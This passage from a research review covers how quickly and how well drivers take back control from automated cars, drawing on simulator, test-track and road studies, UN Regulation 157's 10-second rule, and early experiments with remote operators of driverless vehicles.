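But they knew what a motorway is like. All the traffic was going the same way in marked lanes, and every car kept to a constant speed except in the hazard clips of the second experiment. They also knew what they would have to report and had practised on other clips. Such preparation helps. Tan and Zhang's participants generally scored lower in their first two trials than in later ones, probably because they learned which details the questions would cover.

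An operator who opens a stopped robot's camera feed has no lanes to help organise the scene and no list of things to report. None of these experiments measured how long people take to work out which objects matter.

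## Simulator experiments on how fast and how well drivers take over

Video experiments leave out the physical side of a takeover. Researchers study the whole takeover in driving simulators, where a late or clumsy response can't injure anyone.

### How the experiments work

A participant first practises driving the simulator and switching its automation on and off. In the test drive, the automation steers and controls the speed while she reads, plays a game or does another task. After some minutes the car meets something it cannot handle and sounds a tone. She takes over, and sensors record when she first brakes or steers. The researchers compare drivers who had different time budgets, tasks or alerts. Some also test people who drive the whole route by hand, because a hazard can make drivers brake hard even when they haven't been using automation.

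Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) followed this design in *How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them a demanding visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside, revealing crashed vehicles that blocked the lane. The takeover request sounded at that moment, 5 or 7 s before the car would have hit them. Drivers could brake to a stop or move into the empty middle lane.

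The researchers counted an action only once the driver had turned the wheel by 2 degrees or moved the brake pedal through 10% of its travel, which excluded small movements that only steadied the car. Many later researchers adopted this rule. The analysis covered 28 drivers, after excluding four who had noticed the accident for themselves. Another 13 people drove the same route by hand.

| Average | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
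|---|---|---|
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Gold and Bengler (2014) published times for the earlier steps with the same two budgets. Drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 s with the shorter budget and 0.9 s with the longer one, and touched the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 s.

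Drivers given 7 s to take over braked about one second later than those given 5 s, so they used half of the extra time before acting and had the other half for the manoeuvre. Three drivers in the 5 s group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. Both groups braked and swerved much harder than people who had driven manually throughout. The manual groups had only five and eight people, but this difference was large and statistically clear. The difference in acceleration between the 5 s and 7 s groups was not statistically clear.

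Most drivers who changed lanes looked in the side mirror first, but only a minority looked over their shoulder. The experimenters had left the blind spot empty; on a real motorway, some of these drivers could have steered into a car they had not seen.

### What lengthens takeover time

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Only five experiments used a real car. They analysed the data in three ways because each has a weakness. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to identify causes but left them with no more than 17 comparisons for any one factor. They also looked for correlations across all 520 averages, where the effect of one factor is easily mistaken for that of another. Finally, they fitted a statistical model to all the data that allowed for takeovers being generally faster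 or slower in some experiments than in others.

The comparisons within experiments gave these results:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
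| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert are each based on five or fewer experiments. All three methods showed that people take over later when the situation is less urgent, when they are holding something and when they have been doing a visual task.

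In the model, each condition multiplies the takeover time by a fixed factor. The baseline is 2.15 s, for an urgent takeover at Level 3 with an audible alert, a hands-free visual task and no other road users to consider. Holding a device multiplies the baseline by e^0.231, or 1.26, which gives 2.71 s. Low urgency alone multiplies the baseline by 1.59, which gives 3.43 s. With both factors, a driver holding a phone when a non-urgent request arrives would take about 4.3 s.

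Handheld devices probably matter so much because drivers need time to move their arms back to the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite one of their own experiments, in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to perceive the takeover request and understand it.

Drivers take over faster with practice, which suggests that many published average takeover times are too low for a driver's first takeover. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in several conditions, so they took over more than once. A car owner might have to respond to a takeover request after months without one.

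Age had no clear effect, which is surprising because older people in the brief-glance experiments needed to see a hazard for longer before they could choose a direction. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, for example, younger drivers in dense traffic took over after 3.52 s and older ones after 3.41 s (tabulated in Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*). Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when there is no hurry, or may be less absorbed in the other task.

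### Why drivers with more time act later

Takeover times are hard to interpret because the time budget affects them. Zhang and colleagues quote figures from Eriksson and Stanton, who reviewed 25 takeover studies in 2017 and averaged the results for the four most common budgets. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
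| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Pressing a brake pedal takes less than 3 s, so the drivers with a 7-second budget could presumably have acted sooner. Zhang and colleagues explain the delay using Summala's distinction, originally made for ordinary braking, between a driver's ability to act quickly and her motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors, sits up and moves her seat before she takes over.

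The extremes in the literature show how strong this effect is. Participants in one experiment took an average of 0.87 s to brake for an obvious red stop sign. The longest average in the collection, 19.8 s, comes from an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which drivers took that long because a countdown gave them 60 s.

Takeover time therefore depends on urgency as well as ability. Eriksson and Stanton's averages suggest that cutting the time budget from 7 to 4 s would shorten takeover times by about a second. Drivers might seem to have improved, but they would have only half as much time left for the manoeuvre. Urgency may also explain the odd correlation in which drivers acted slightly sooner when they faced a more complex decision, because the experiments with complex decisions also tended to be the urgent ones.

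Drivers take longer to take over without time pressure than with it. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a median difference of 2.1 to 3.5 s, depending on what the driver was doing.

### Why an average makes a poor safety limit

A time budget has to be long enough for slow drivers as well as typical ones. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes simulations in which Eriksson and Stanton put drivers under no time pressure. Takeovers took from 1.9 s to 25.7 s, and the university's researchers urged designers to plan for this range instead of the average.

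Most takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slower ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (the correlation between the average and the standard deviation was 0.82). Something that delays a typical driver by half a second may therefore delay the slowest drivers by much more.

The published averages also leave out the worst cases. A driver who never responds has no takeover time to include, and an experiment that ends in a collision after 7 s cannot produce a takeover time of 9 s. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot show which time budget would be safe.

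Other reviewers have been more willing to suggest a figure. Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than 7 s too short for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues thought 10 s seemed adequate. Both figures are reasonable summaries of the experiments reviewed, but those experiments were small. If one driver in a thousand needs 30 s, an experiment with 30 people will almost certainly not include such a driver.

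### Looking up, taking hold and checking the mirrors

German insurers more usefully measured how long it took for 90% of drivers to complete each step. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people aged 20 to 76. One group drove by hand, one watched the road while the car drove itself, one read articles on a tablet and one played Tetris on it. The researchers chose Tetris because it is hard to put down. Each person went through five motorway situations at 120 km/h.

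| Step | Time by which 90% of the most distracted drivers had done it |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3 to 4 s |
| Put their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7 to 8 s |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12 to 15 s |

Kuehn and colleagues treat the last step as a sign that the driver is aware of the traffic situation. If so, many drivers took control several seconds before they knew what was behind them or how fast they were going. The car travels 267 m in 8 s and 500 m in 15 s.

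Automation accounts for only part of the 12 to 15 s. The distracted drivers made these checks up to 5 s later than people driving by hand, who heard a warning at the same point. Some manual drivers must therefore have taken at least 7 s after the warning to look at a mirror or the speedometer. They had less need to look because they had been following the traffic, so the comparison probably understates how much the distracted drivers had to catch up on. But a glance at a mirror is only indirect evidence that a driver understands the scene.

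The distracted drivers also braked for critical events in front of them as promptly as the manual drivers, kept similar distances from the cars ahead and drove slightly slower. They seem to have lacked knowledge mainly about the traffic behind and beside them, which matters most when a driver has to change lanes.

The drivers knew that the automation would keep working until they switched it off, so they had little reason to rush. If a driver had not taken over after 10 s, the car stopped itself, which happened in some cases. Kuehn and colleagues recommend a takeover period of more than 8 s so that at least 90% of drivers react correctly, though the car would still have to protect the rest.

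Distraction made the drivers slower to take over. Ninety per cent of those who had been watching the road had their hands on the wheel after about 2.5 s.

### How long driving takes to settle

In an experiment at Stanford University, 27 people, most of them students, rode in a simulated self-driving car at 45 mph. They had no other task, and most watched the road. A voice announced an emergency, and the automation immediately switched off and stopped steering. This happened 2, 5 or 8 s before a bend where roadworks closed a lane. Three of the nine people who had 2 s failed to stay in the open lane: one left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. Everyone who had 5 or 8 s got through.

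Two seconds was clearly too short, even for people who were watching. The evidence that 5 s is enough is weaker, because each group had only nine people. Even if a quarter of all drivers would crash with 5 s, there would be about an 8% chance that nobody in a group of nine crashed. People with 8 s felt more comfortable than those with 5 s, but some were puzzled at first about why the automation had stopped, because they could not yet see the roadworks.

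Driving can stay unsteady for some time after the takeover. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched the automation off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, reports that drivers in that experiment took up to 40 s to regain stable control, and that their steering settled sooner when they expected the change.

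Pampel and colleagues then tested whether a long warning would help. Sixteen people each made four drives in which the car followed slow traffic at 40 mph. They had either 5 or 50 s of warning before they took control, and either played Tetris or did not. They could not take over early, which removed the usual problem that people with longer warnings choose to act later. The traffic cleared just before the automation stopped, so a driver who understood the new situation would speed up.

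Drivers with the long warning sped up sooner. They averaged 63.9 mph over the next minute, compared with 60.7 mph after the short warning, although the gap almost closed by the end. Pampel and colleagues see this as a sign of better situation awareness. That is plausible, but speed is an indirect measure, and several measures of where drivers looked did not differ between the warnings.

After drives without the game, people took several seconds to hold a steady position in their lane, and up to 25 s after the short warning. Surprisingly, the researchers found no such delay after drives with the game. They suggest that Tetris may have kept people alert. Alternatively, people who were watching the road may have turned the wheel to try to take over before the simulator allowed it. With only 16 participants, the experiment was too small to determine which explanation is right, but it shows that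 steady steering is a poor guide to awareness.

### Films, puzzles and cotton-wool popcorn

The most detailed recent test of everyday distractions is the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). In British law, a user-in-charge sits in the driver's seat and need not watch the road while the car drives itself, but must be able to take over. The study's summary lists 97 participants, but its account of the analysis lists 96. The researchers used data from 87 of them, 63 at University College London and 24 at Loughborough University.

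Each person completed eight motorway trips of two to four minutes in a simulator. In some, the car was doing 68 mph when roadworks signs appeared, so the driver needed to slow down. In others, it was doing 37 mph in heavy traffic that then cleared, so the driver needed to speed up. Participants did nothing on two of the trips and had an activity on the other six. The activities were watching a film on a phone in a cradle, playing Tetris on a handheld phone, reading a magazine, doing a word search or sudoku, sipping water, and pretending to eat popcorn by dropping cotton balls into a cup strapped to their chest.

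A beep and a written message then prompted the drivers to take control. The researchers had asked them to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe, and allowed 30 seconds. The researchers did not mention the 10-second limit in the rules for automated lane-keeping systems. Drivers at UCL took control by moving the wheel or a pedal, while those at Loughborough said "Ready to drive" and a researcher pressed a button.

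| Activity | Average takeover time, UCL | Average takeover time, Loughborough | Stopped and put it away, UCL | Stopped and put it away, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, heavy traffic | 3.1 s | 3.2 s | n/a | n/a |
| None, roadworks | 3.1 s | 3.6 s | n/a | n/a |
| Water | 3.1 s | 3.9 s | 88% | 88% |
| "Popcorn" | 4.0 s | 4.6 s | 81% | 79% |
| Film | 4.3 s | 4.6 s | 16% | 44% |
| Magazine | 4.3 s | 4.5 s | over 90% | over 90% |
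| Puzzle | 4.4 s | 4.7 s | 80% | 83% |
| Tetris | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 12% | 83% |

At UCL, people watching a film took over about as quickly, on average, as people reading a magazine. But most of the film watchers left the film running after they took over, while nearly all the magazine readers had put the magazine away. Some people who had been playing Tetris on a phone kept glancing back at it, or tried again to turn off the game's music while driving.

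Far more Tetris players put the game away at Loughborough than at UCL. Having to say "Ready to drive" may have prompted them to finish with the phone first, although the study did not test this.

Individual takeover times ranged from 0.7 s, after drinking water, to 24.4 s, after reading a magazine. Most people took over within 10 s. One cause of longer delays was putting the lid back on a pen. We can roughly estimate how common such delays were from the average and standard deviation, which were 4.58 s and 3.18 s for Tetris at UCL. If these times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times with a long slow tail, about 6% of takeovers would take longer than 10 s. The curve predicts a median of 3.8 s, and the measured median was 3.74 s, so it fits well in the middle.

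Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked from the takeover request until they had driven by hand for 30 s. They spent more than 21 s looking at the road and under 2 s looking at the speedometer. On average, they looked at the rear-view mirror for a quarter of a second and the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second. Five people did not look at a mirror on any of their trips.

The researchers consider this worrying, but the simulation gave drivers little reason to use the mirrors. The car was in the left-hand lane, no other vehicle changed lanes or overtook, and drivers only had to change speed. They may have learned this over eight trips. Still, a driver about to slow from 68 to 50 mph should want to know whether a lorry is close behind.

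The researchers tested whether drivers had understood the situation by measuring how long they took to reach a suitable speed. At the roadworks, this meant slowing to 60 mph after a 50 mph sign came into view. The UCL drivers took between 14 and 19 s on average, depending on the activity, while the Loughborough drivers took less than 5 s. Such a large gap between two versions of the same scene is probably due to differences between the simulators or procedures. The measure also did not distinguish distracted from undistracted drivers at UCL, where those who had been doing nothing took 18.9 s and Tetris players took 19.0 s.

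The drivers' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between activities either, though one participant said that after playing Tetris "you kind of forget where you are".

The study also excluded people who wear glasses, some of whom would need to swap reading glasses for driving glasses during a takeover. It included no fully manual trips, so we can't tell how much of the poor lane-keeping or mirror use was normal for these drivers. It is better evidence about what people do with their phones in the first few seconds than about when they understand the road.

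### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

A car could set a different time budget for each takeover instead of using one for everyone. After reviewing 100 articles, Liang and colleagues propose a simple formula:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would estimate how long this driver needs in this situation, then add enough extra time for a safe and comfortable takeover. A driver holding a tablet in dense traffic would get an earlier request than one watching an empty road.

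Liang and colleagues think takeover quality follows an upside-down U, improving as the time budget rises above the predicted takeover time, then getting worse if the budget becomes needlessly long. They don't say how many seconds is best. The evidence for the improvement is good, since several experiments found that rushed drivers braked and swerved hard. The decline is less certain, because some of the studies they reviewed found that very long budgets brought little further improvement, which doesn't show that they make takeovers worse. Huang and Pitts warned, however, that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

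Predicting how long a driver needs to take over would be difficult, because the time available changes how long people take. A car might record that its owner usually takes over after 3 s when she has 7 s, and start giving her less time. She would then act sooner, and the car's software could wrongly classify the extra time as unnecessary.

The formula also treats the takeover time as ending when the driver first deliberately brakes or steers. Liang and colleagues chose this over the moment the driver grasps the wheel, because grasping is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations. But drivers in the German insurers' experiment switched off the automation several seconds before they had checked their mirrors and speed, so the buffer would have to cover that gap as well as the manoeuvre.

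Even a perfect prediction of takeover time would not help if the car detected the problem too late. A car can warn the driver of a motorway exit 50 s ahead, but not of a crash hidden behind the vehicle in front. To give the driver 15 s at 120 km/h, it must detect the problem from 500 m away. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, which would give drivers more time instead of trying to make them react faster.

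## Test tracks and public roads: do the simulator times hold?

People in a driving simulator know they can't be hurt, and most simulators don't reproduce the forces that drivers feel when a real car brakes or turns. Either difference could change how quickly and how smoothly people take over. Experiments in real cars can check this, but there are few of them, and most takeovers tested on public roads have involved no hazard because researchers can't put ordinary drivers in front of a real crash.

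### Cones on a test track

Pipkorn and colleagues set up a mild hazard on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. Their 17 drivers, aged 29 to 63, worked for Volvo but not on automated driving. A second driver steered from the back seat so that the car appeared to drive itself, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The participants played a game on a tablet while the car followed another at up to 70 km/h.

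After 4.5 or 14 minutes, the car sounded a tone, tightened the seat belt and displayed a message giving the driver 6 s to switch off the automation. At that point the car was 9 to 11 s from a set of cones the driver would have to steer through. The car in front hid the cones for the first 5 to 7 s.

Drivers took 2.91 s on average to take over after the short automated drive and 3.53 s after the long one. Four drivers released the buttons too soon after the long drive and had to press them again. Without those four, the long-drive average was 3.12 s, so the buttons accounted for much of the difference between the drives. The track average for both drives together was 3.22 s, close to the value of about 3.20 s that the mostly simulator-based data collected by Zhang's team predict for a time budget of 10 s.

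Track and simulator results agree less well on how people drive after taking control. Nobody on the track crashed, and drivers began steering slightly earlier after automation than when driving by hand. Peak sideways acceleration was only a little higher after automation, at about 1.5 m/s² compared with 1.3 m/s². In the BMW simulator experiment, drivers who had just taken over braked and swerved more than twice as hard as manual drivers.

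The track drivers may have steered earlier for reasons other than being in a real car. Most of them had their hands on the wheel and the automation off before they could see the cones, whereas the BMW drivers heard the request just as the crashed vehicles came into view. The track drivers were also going more slowly and had already driven through the same cones twice by hand, so practice may explain the difference. The experiment suggests that a request helps more if it comes before the driver has something to avoid.

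### Takeovers on public roads

In 25 of the 34 takeovers on the track, drivers looked at the instrument display before they looked at the road. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, found a similar pattern on public roads. They gave 30 drivers four takeover requests each, which drew their eyes away from the road towards the instruments. A written takeover message may therefore delay the first proper look at the traffic.

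Drivers may also return to steady driving sooner on a real road than in a simulator. The test-track paper cites an experiment on public roads in which every driver took over safely and drove steadily again within 5 s, much less than the 40 s that Merat's team measured in a simulator. But nothing happened after the public-road takeovers that might have unsettled the drivers.

In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared a road and a simulator. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on two English motorways, the M40 and M42, and 26 others drove a simulated motorway. A recorded voice asked them to resume control, and the researchers told them to do so only when they felt it was safe. There was no deadline or hazard.

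| Time to take over | Road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.21 s | 1.97 s |
| Median | 3.08 s | 4.56 s |
| Longest | 15.41 s | 25.75 s |

The road drivers were about 1.5 s faster, which the researchers attribute mainly to the greater sense of risk. That is plausible, but other differences between the groups could also explain part of the gap. The road drivers could take over by braking, steering or pushing a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. The road drivers also had extra training for insurance purposes and a safety driver beside them.

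The researchers also report a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of times, and conclude that simulators are a valid way to study takeovers. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they sorted each set from shortest to longest before comparing them, and two sorted lists almost always correlate strongly. It shows that both sets have a similar shape, with a long tail of slow takeovers, but not that holding a phone, for example, delays drivers by the same amount in both places.

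The road drivers also hadn't been out of the loop for long. The voice asked them to switch the automation on or off every 30 to 45 s, they had no other task, and the researchers had reminded them that they were responsible for the car. Some still took more than 10 s. They may have been waiting for a safe moment, as instructed, but a car handing over control would still have to wait for them.

### Drivers who are already watching

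The shortest times on real roads come from professional test drivers. California's early rules required companies testing automated vehicles to report how long their drivers took to resume manual control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Liang and colleagues report that Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi's analysis of the state's data from 2014 to 2017 covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. Liang's team calculated an overall average of 1.14 s, less than half the 2.72 s average in the experimental literature.

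Liang and colleagues treat this as a difference between real cars and simulators, but the drivers' task also differed. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, report that the companies trained the drivers and told them to take control whenever they felt it necessary. The drivers were constantly alert, so they did not have to put down a phone or look up.

They also expected the automation to fail. Mercedes-Benz's test cars handed over control, or their drivers took it, 980 times per 1,000 miles in the first reporting period.

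California defined the time as the interval from the alert to the moment the driver assumed manual control. A test driver who saw a badly marked junction coming could have worked out the problem before the alert sounded, and the log would not include the time that took. Google's drivers also took control 69 times for safety reasons without waiting for an alert. Google simulated what would have happened if they had not taken control, and 13 of those cases ended in a collision.

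Dixit and colleagues found average reaction times in the logs of 0.83 s for Google and 0.84 s for Mercedes-Benz, and point out that drivers in an earlier experiment took 0.82 s to brake in a test car. These are therefore roughly the times people need to act when they are watching, trained and ready. They are a lower bound for the average takeover, and a driver who has been reading will probably take longer. Even the test drivers were sometimes slow, since the standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 s, larger than the average, which is only possible for reaction times if a few are much longer than the rest.

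BMW's researchers obtained similar times from ordinary drivers who were paying attention. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested 20 people on highways around Phoenix, Arizona, and had usable video of 18. While each participant's hands were off the wheel, a safety driver in the passenger seat secretly made the car drift towards the hard shoulder. Participants started to correct the drift 0.4 to 1.4 s after it began. They were quicker when the car also sounded a warning, even though the warned drift always came first, when they had less practice.

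All of them responded before the safety driver had to, although some steered so hard that the safety driver then helped steady the car. The task required little understanding, because the correct response when the car drifts right is to steer left. The safety driver also caused a drift only when the shoulder was clear and the participant was attentive.

Drivers who are watching the road can still take over badly when the task is harder. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Favaro, Eurich and colleagues told 40 people to monitor a simulated car, which then handed over control on an S-shaped bend. The car strayed out of its lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one driver described the takeover as successful. On average, the car drifted up to 0.9 m from the centre of the lane at 55 mph and up to 2 m at 65 mph.

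### The 10-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems that steer and control speed without needing the driver's attention. It came into force in January 2021, and the UN lists 57 parties to it. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

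Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem. It must also do so if the system develops a fault, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

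A camera or other sensor must check that the driver is available. If the car hasn't detected at least two signs of this in the past 30 s, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, it must sound a warning. It must then issue a takeover request within another 15 s. A driver who falls asleep should therefore get a takeover request within about 45 s.

| Time after the request | What the car must do if the driver does not respond |
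|---|---|
| 0 s | Keep driving, and turn off films or games on its own screens |
| By 4 s | Make the warning stronger |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin slowing to a stop, with hazard lights on |
| About 14 s from 60 km/h, or 19 s from 130 km/h | Come to a standstill |

In the last row, the car is assumed to hold its speed for 10 s and then brake at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this kind of stop. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), it travels 361 m before it starts to brake and another 163 m while braking, so it would need to request a takeover at least 524 m before a motorway exit. The driver can still take over during the stop, which in practice gives her up to 19 s.

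The 10 s is not guaranteed. If the system or vehicle has a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin its stop immediately.

### Is 10 seconds enough?

The regulation requires enough time for a safe transition but does not explain why the figure is 10 s. The best argument for the figure is that the car remains responsible for driving throughout the wait. An approved car must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. Drivers in the BMW experiment had 5 or 7 s to avoid a crash site, but a car that meets the regulation should brake for it whether or not the driver responds. If the car works as required, a slow driver usually causes an unnecessary stop instead of a collision.

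Most drivers also take over well within 10 s. Drivers took about 3 s on average on both the test track and the English motorways, and most distracted drivers in the German insurers' simulator switched off the automation within 8 s.

The Department for Transport questioned whether 10 s is enough after some of its simulator participants took longer. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 s to regain control. An unnecessary stop can also be dangerous. The car should choose the safest place it can reach, but if it can't change lanes it will stop in its own lane, possibly on a fast motorway.

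A more serious objection concerns drivers who respond quickly. The car waits 10 s for someone who does nothing, but it can hand over control much sooner to someone who takes hold of the wheel. It must first confirm that she is attentive, which it may do by checking that she is looking mainly at the road ahead. This doesn't show whether she knows about the lorry behind her. If she takes over after 4 s but takes as long to check a mirror and the speedometer as some of the German insurers' drivers, she will be in control for at least 8 s before she checks them.

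Once she takes over, the regulation does not allow the car to switch automatically to a lower level of automation that keeps steering for her. The car may reduce its steering help gradually, and emergency braking stays on. Extending the wait from 10 to 20 s would give slow drivers more time but would not help her. Ten seconds seems a reasonable time to wait before stopping the car, but it is not evidence that a driver who has already taken over understands the traffic.

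Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. The regulation requires approved cars to record how the system and the driver interact. These records could show how long owners take to respond to a takeover request after months without one, which short experiments with practised participants cannot measure.

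## Experiments with remote operators of vehicles

When a Level 4 car with nobody on board gets stuck, it sends a request to a remote operator, who may never have seen the street before. Researchers have started to measure how long people take to handle these requests. Most have timed the whole task, from accepting the request to getting the car moving again, and understanding the scene takes only part of that time.

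### The stages of a remote intervention

For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine people with at least a year's experience of teleoperation to describe what the car and the operator each do. They combined the answers into 12 steps, which the table below groups into seven stages. The example comes from a German Aerospace Center experiment described in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024). In it, a car has stopped at a puddle because it can't distinguish the buildings reflected in the water from a real obstacle.

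| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Alert | The car stops and sends a request |
| Connection | The operator accepts the request and the camera pictures open |
| Orientation | He works out where the car is, which way it faces and what is around it |
| Diagnosis | He sees that the "obstacle" is a reflection |
| Decision | He judges that the car can drive straight on |
| Action | He presses a button to let it proceed |
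| Hand-back | He watches the car drive on, ready to step in, and then disconnects |

Drivers sometimes act before they understand a scene, but the experts said that remote operators assess the situation first and take over only once the car has reached a safe state. German law similarly requires the car to bring itself to a safe stop before the operator steps in. It also requires that the car not need the operator's help within a set time.

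### What the operator is missing

A driver in the car can feel it slowing, hear a horn behind her and turn her head, but Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) point out in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* that a remote operator usually has a picture of limited size with no real depth. Schrank and colleagues cite earlier work in which people watching a remote place by video were poor at keeping their bearings and identifying objects.

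Engineers can replace some of the sound and motion cues that remote operators lack. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, describe a system in Las Vegas that plays street sounds through the operator's headphones and shows on screen how hard the car is braking or turning. Sound seems to matter more for remote driving than for remote assistance. Five of Wolf and Diermeyer's experts considered remote driving, and all five rated outside sound as necessary during the handover. The four who considered remote assistance rated it lower on average.

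The operator has also missed the last minute of the trip. In *Far Out*, a thesis on interfaces for remote operators, Graf (2024) collected 80 kinds of information an operator might need, including what has recently gone wrong with the car, where that happened and what the car did. Ten people from the car industry then chose the information they would want if a car were blocked at a crossroads, which reduced the list to 20 items. Eight gave the top rating to a view all round the car, eight to information about obstacles, and six to the car's recent and expected problems.

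None of the ten participants had relevant experience of controlling automated cars remotely. The example may also have made knowing what happened before the car stopped seem less important than it is. If an obstacle is blocking the car, the camera shows why it has stopped, but an operator would need the history more if a cyclist had made the car brake and then ridden out of view.

### What people take in from a driving video

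Clare Mutzenich, a psychologist at Royal Holloway, University of London, studied how people build awareness from this kind of video. She and her colleagues first examined what people notice when nobody tells them what to look for. They filmed a 32-minute drive around Egham, in southern England, and cut it into eight videos of motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets. Ten people watched the videos online and, when each one stopped, described aloud what was happening and what could happen next.

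The researchers sorted everything people mentioned into a taxonomy of what makes up awareness of a remote road scene. People moved back and forth between explaining the scene and predicting what would follow, and the researchers concluded that awareness does not build up strictly one level at a time, contrary to what some uses of Endsley's three levels imply. This is plausible, but people gave their descriptions after the video had ended, so the descriptions can't show how fast or in what order they had understood things.

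In a small preliminary trial, people were unsure what to say, so the researchers added a worked example. Participants therefore had some idea of what the researchers wanted to hear about, even though there were no fixed questions.

In her thesis, Mutzenich (2022), *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, went on to develop a set of questions for scoring awareness of driving videos. A statistical analysis of the answers suggested that they measured four things:

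- the surroundings and the layout of the road
- hazards that might develop
- the car's own movements
- other road users

#### Extra camera feeds

Mutzenich then used 16 driving videos to test whether a rear view or sound improved people's awareness. People scored worse with the rear view, which is surprising because a driver without mirrors would be at a disadvantage.

One possible reason is that looking at a second view leaves less time for the first. In the timed-video experiments by Lu and colleagues, people spent much of the first few seconds looking at the mirrors. If a video is short and most of the questions are about the road ahead, looking at the rear view could easily lower a person's total score. The result therefore doesn't show that operators would be safer without a rear camera, especially when they need to reverse or change lanes.

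Mutzenich also studied remote forklift operation, comparing flat and curved monitors. The comments she gathered were more favourable to extra video feeds, and described the ability to vary the feeds as a strength of remote working. An operator may benefit from a camera view he can call up when needed, even if the same view distracts him when it is always on screen. Graf designed a system along these lines that uses the operator's head position and gaze direction to predict which camera he needs.

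#### Headset or screen

In another experiment, Mutzenich showed people 360-degree driving videos either in a headset or on a screen and asked them to choose between responses as quickly as they could. People who used the headset chose faster and were correct more often. The two groups also moved their eyes differently.

A headset lets people look around by turning their heads, which may help them find their bearings. But short laboratory sessions are a poor guide to how operators would cope with a headset over a working day. Nick, Käppler and Deml warn in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* that headsets could put an extra load on operators during shifts of several hours.

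One aim of Mutzenich's thesis was to find out how long a remote operator needs to build awareness. Its abstract ranks the displays but does not give a time. The decision times from the headset experiment do not by themselves measure how long awareness takes, because someone can choose the right response before understanding the rest of the scene, or hesitate after understanding it.

### How long a whole intervention takes

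Three German experiments produced times in seconds. The one at the German Aerospace Center had the most realistic workplace, with seven screens for video, maps, requests and the state of the car. Its 34 participants, aged 23 to 31, all had the kind of engineering qualification that German law requires for this job.

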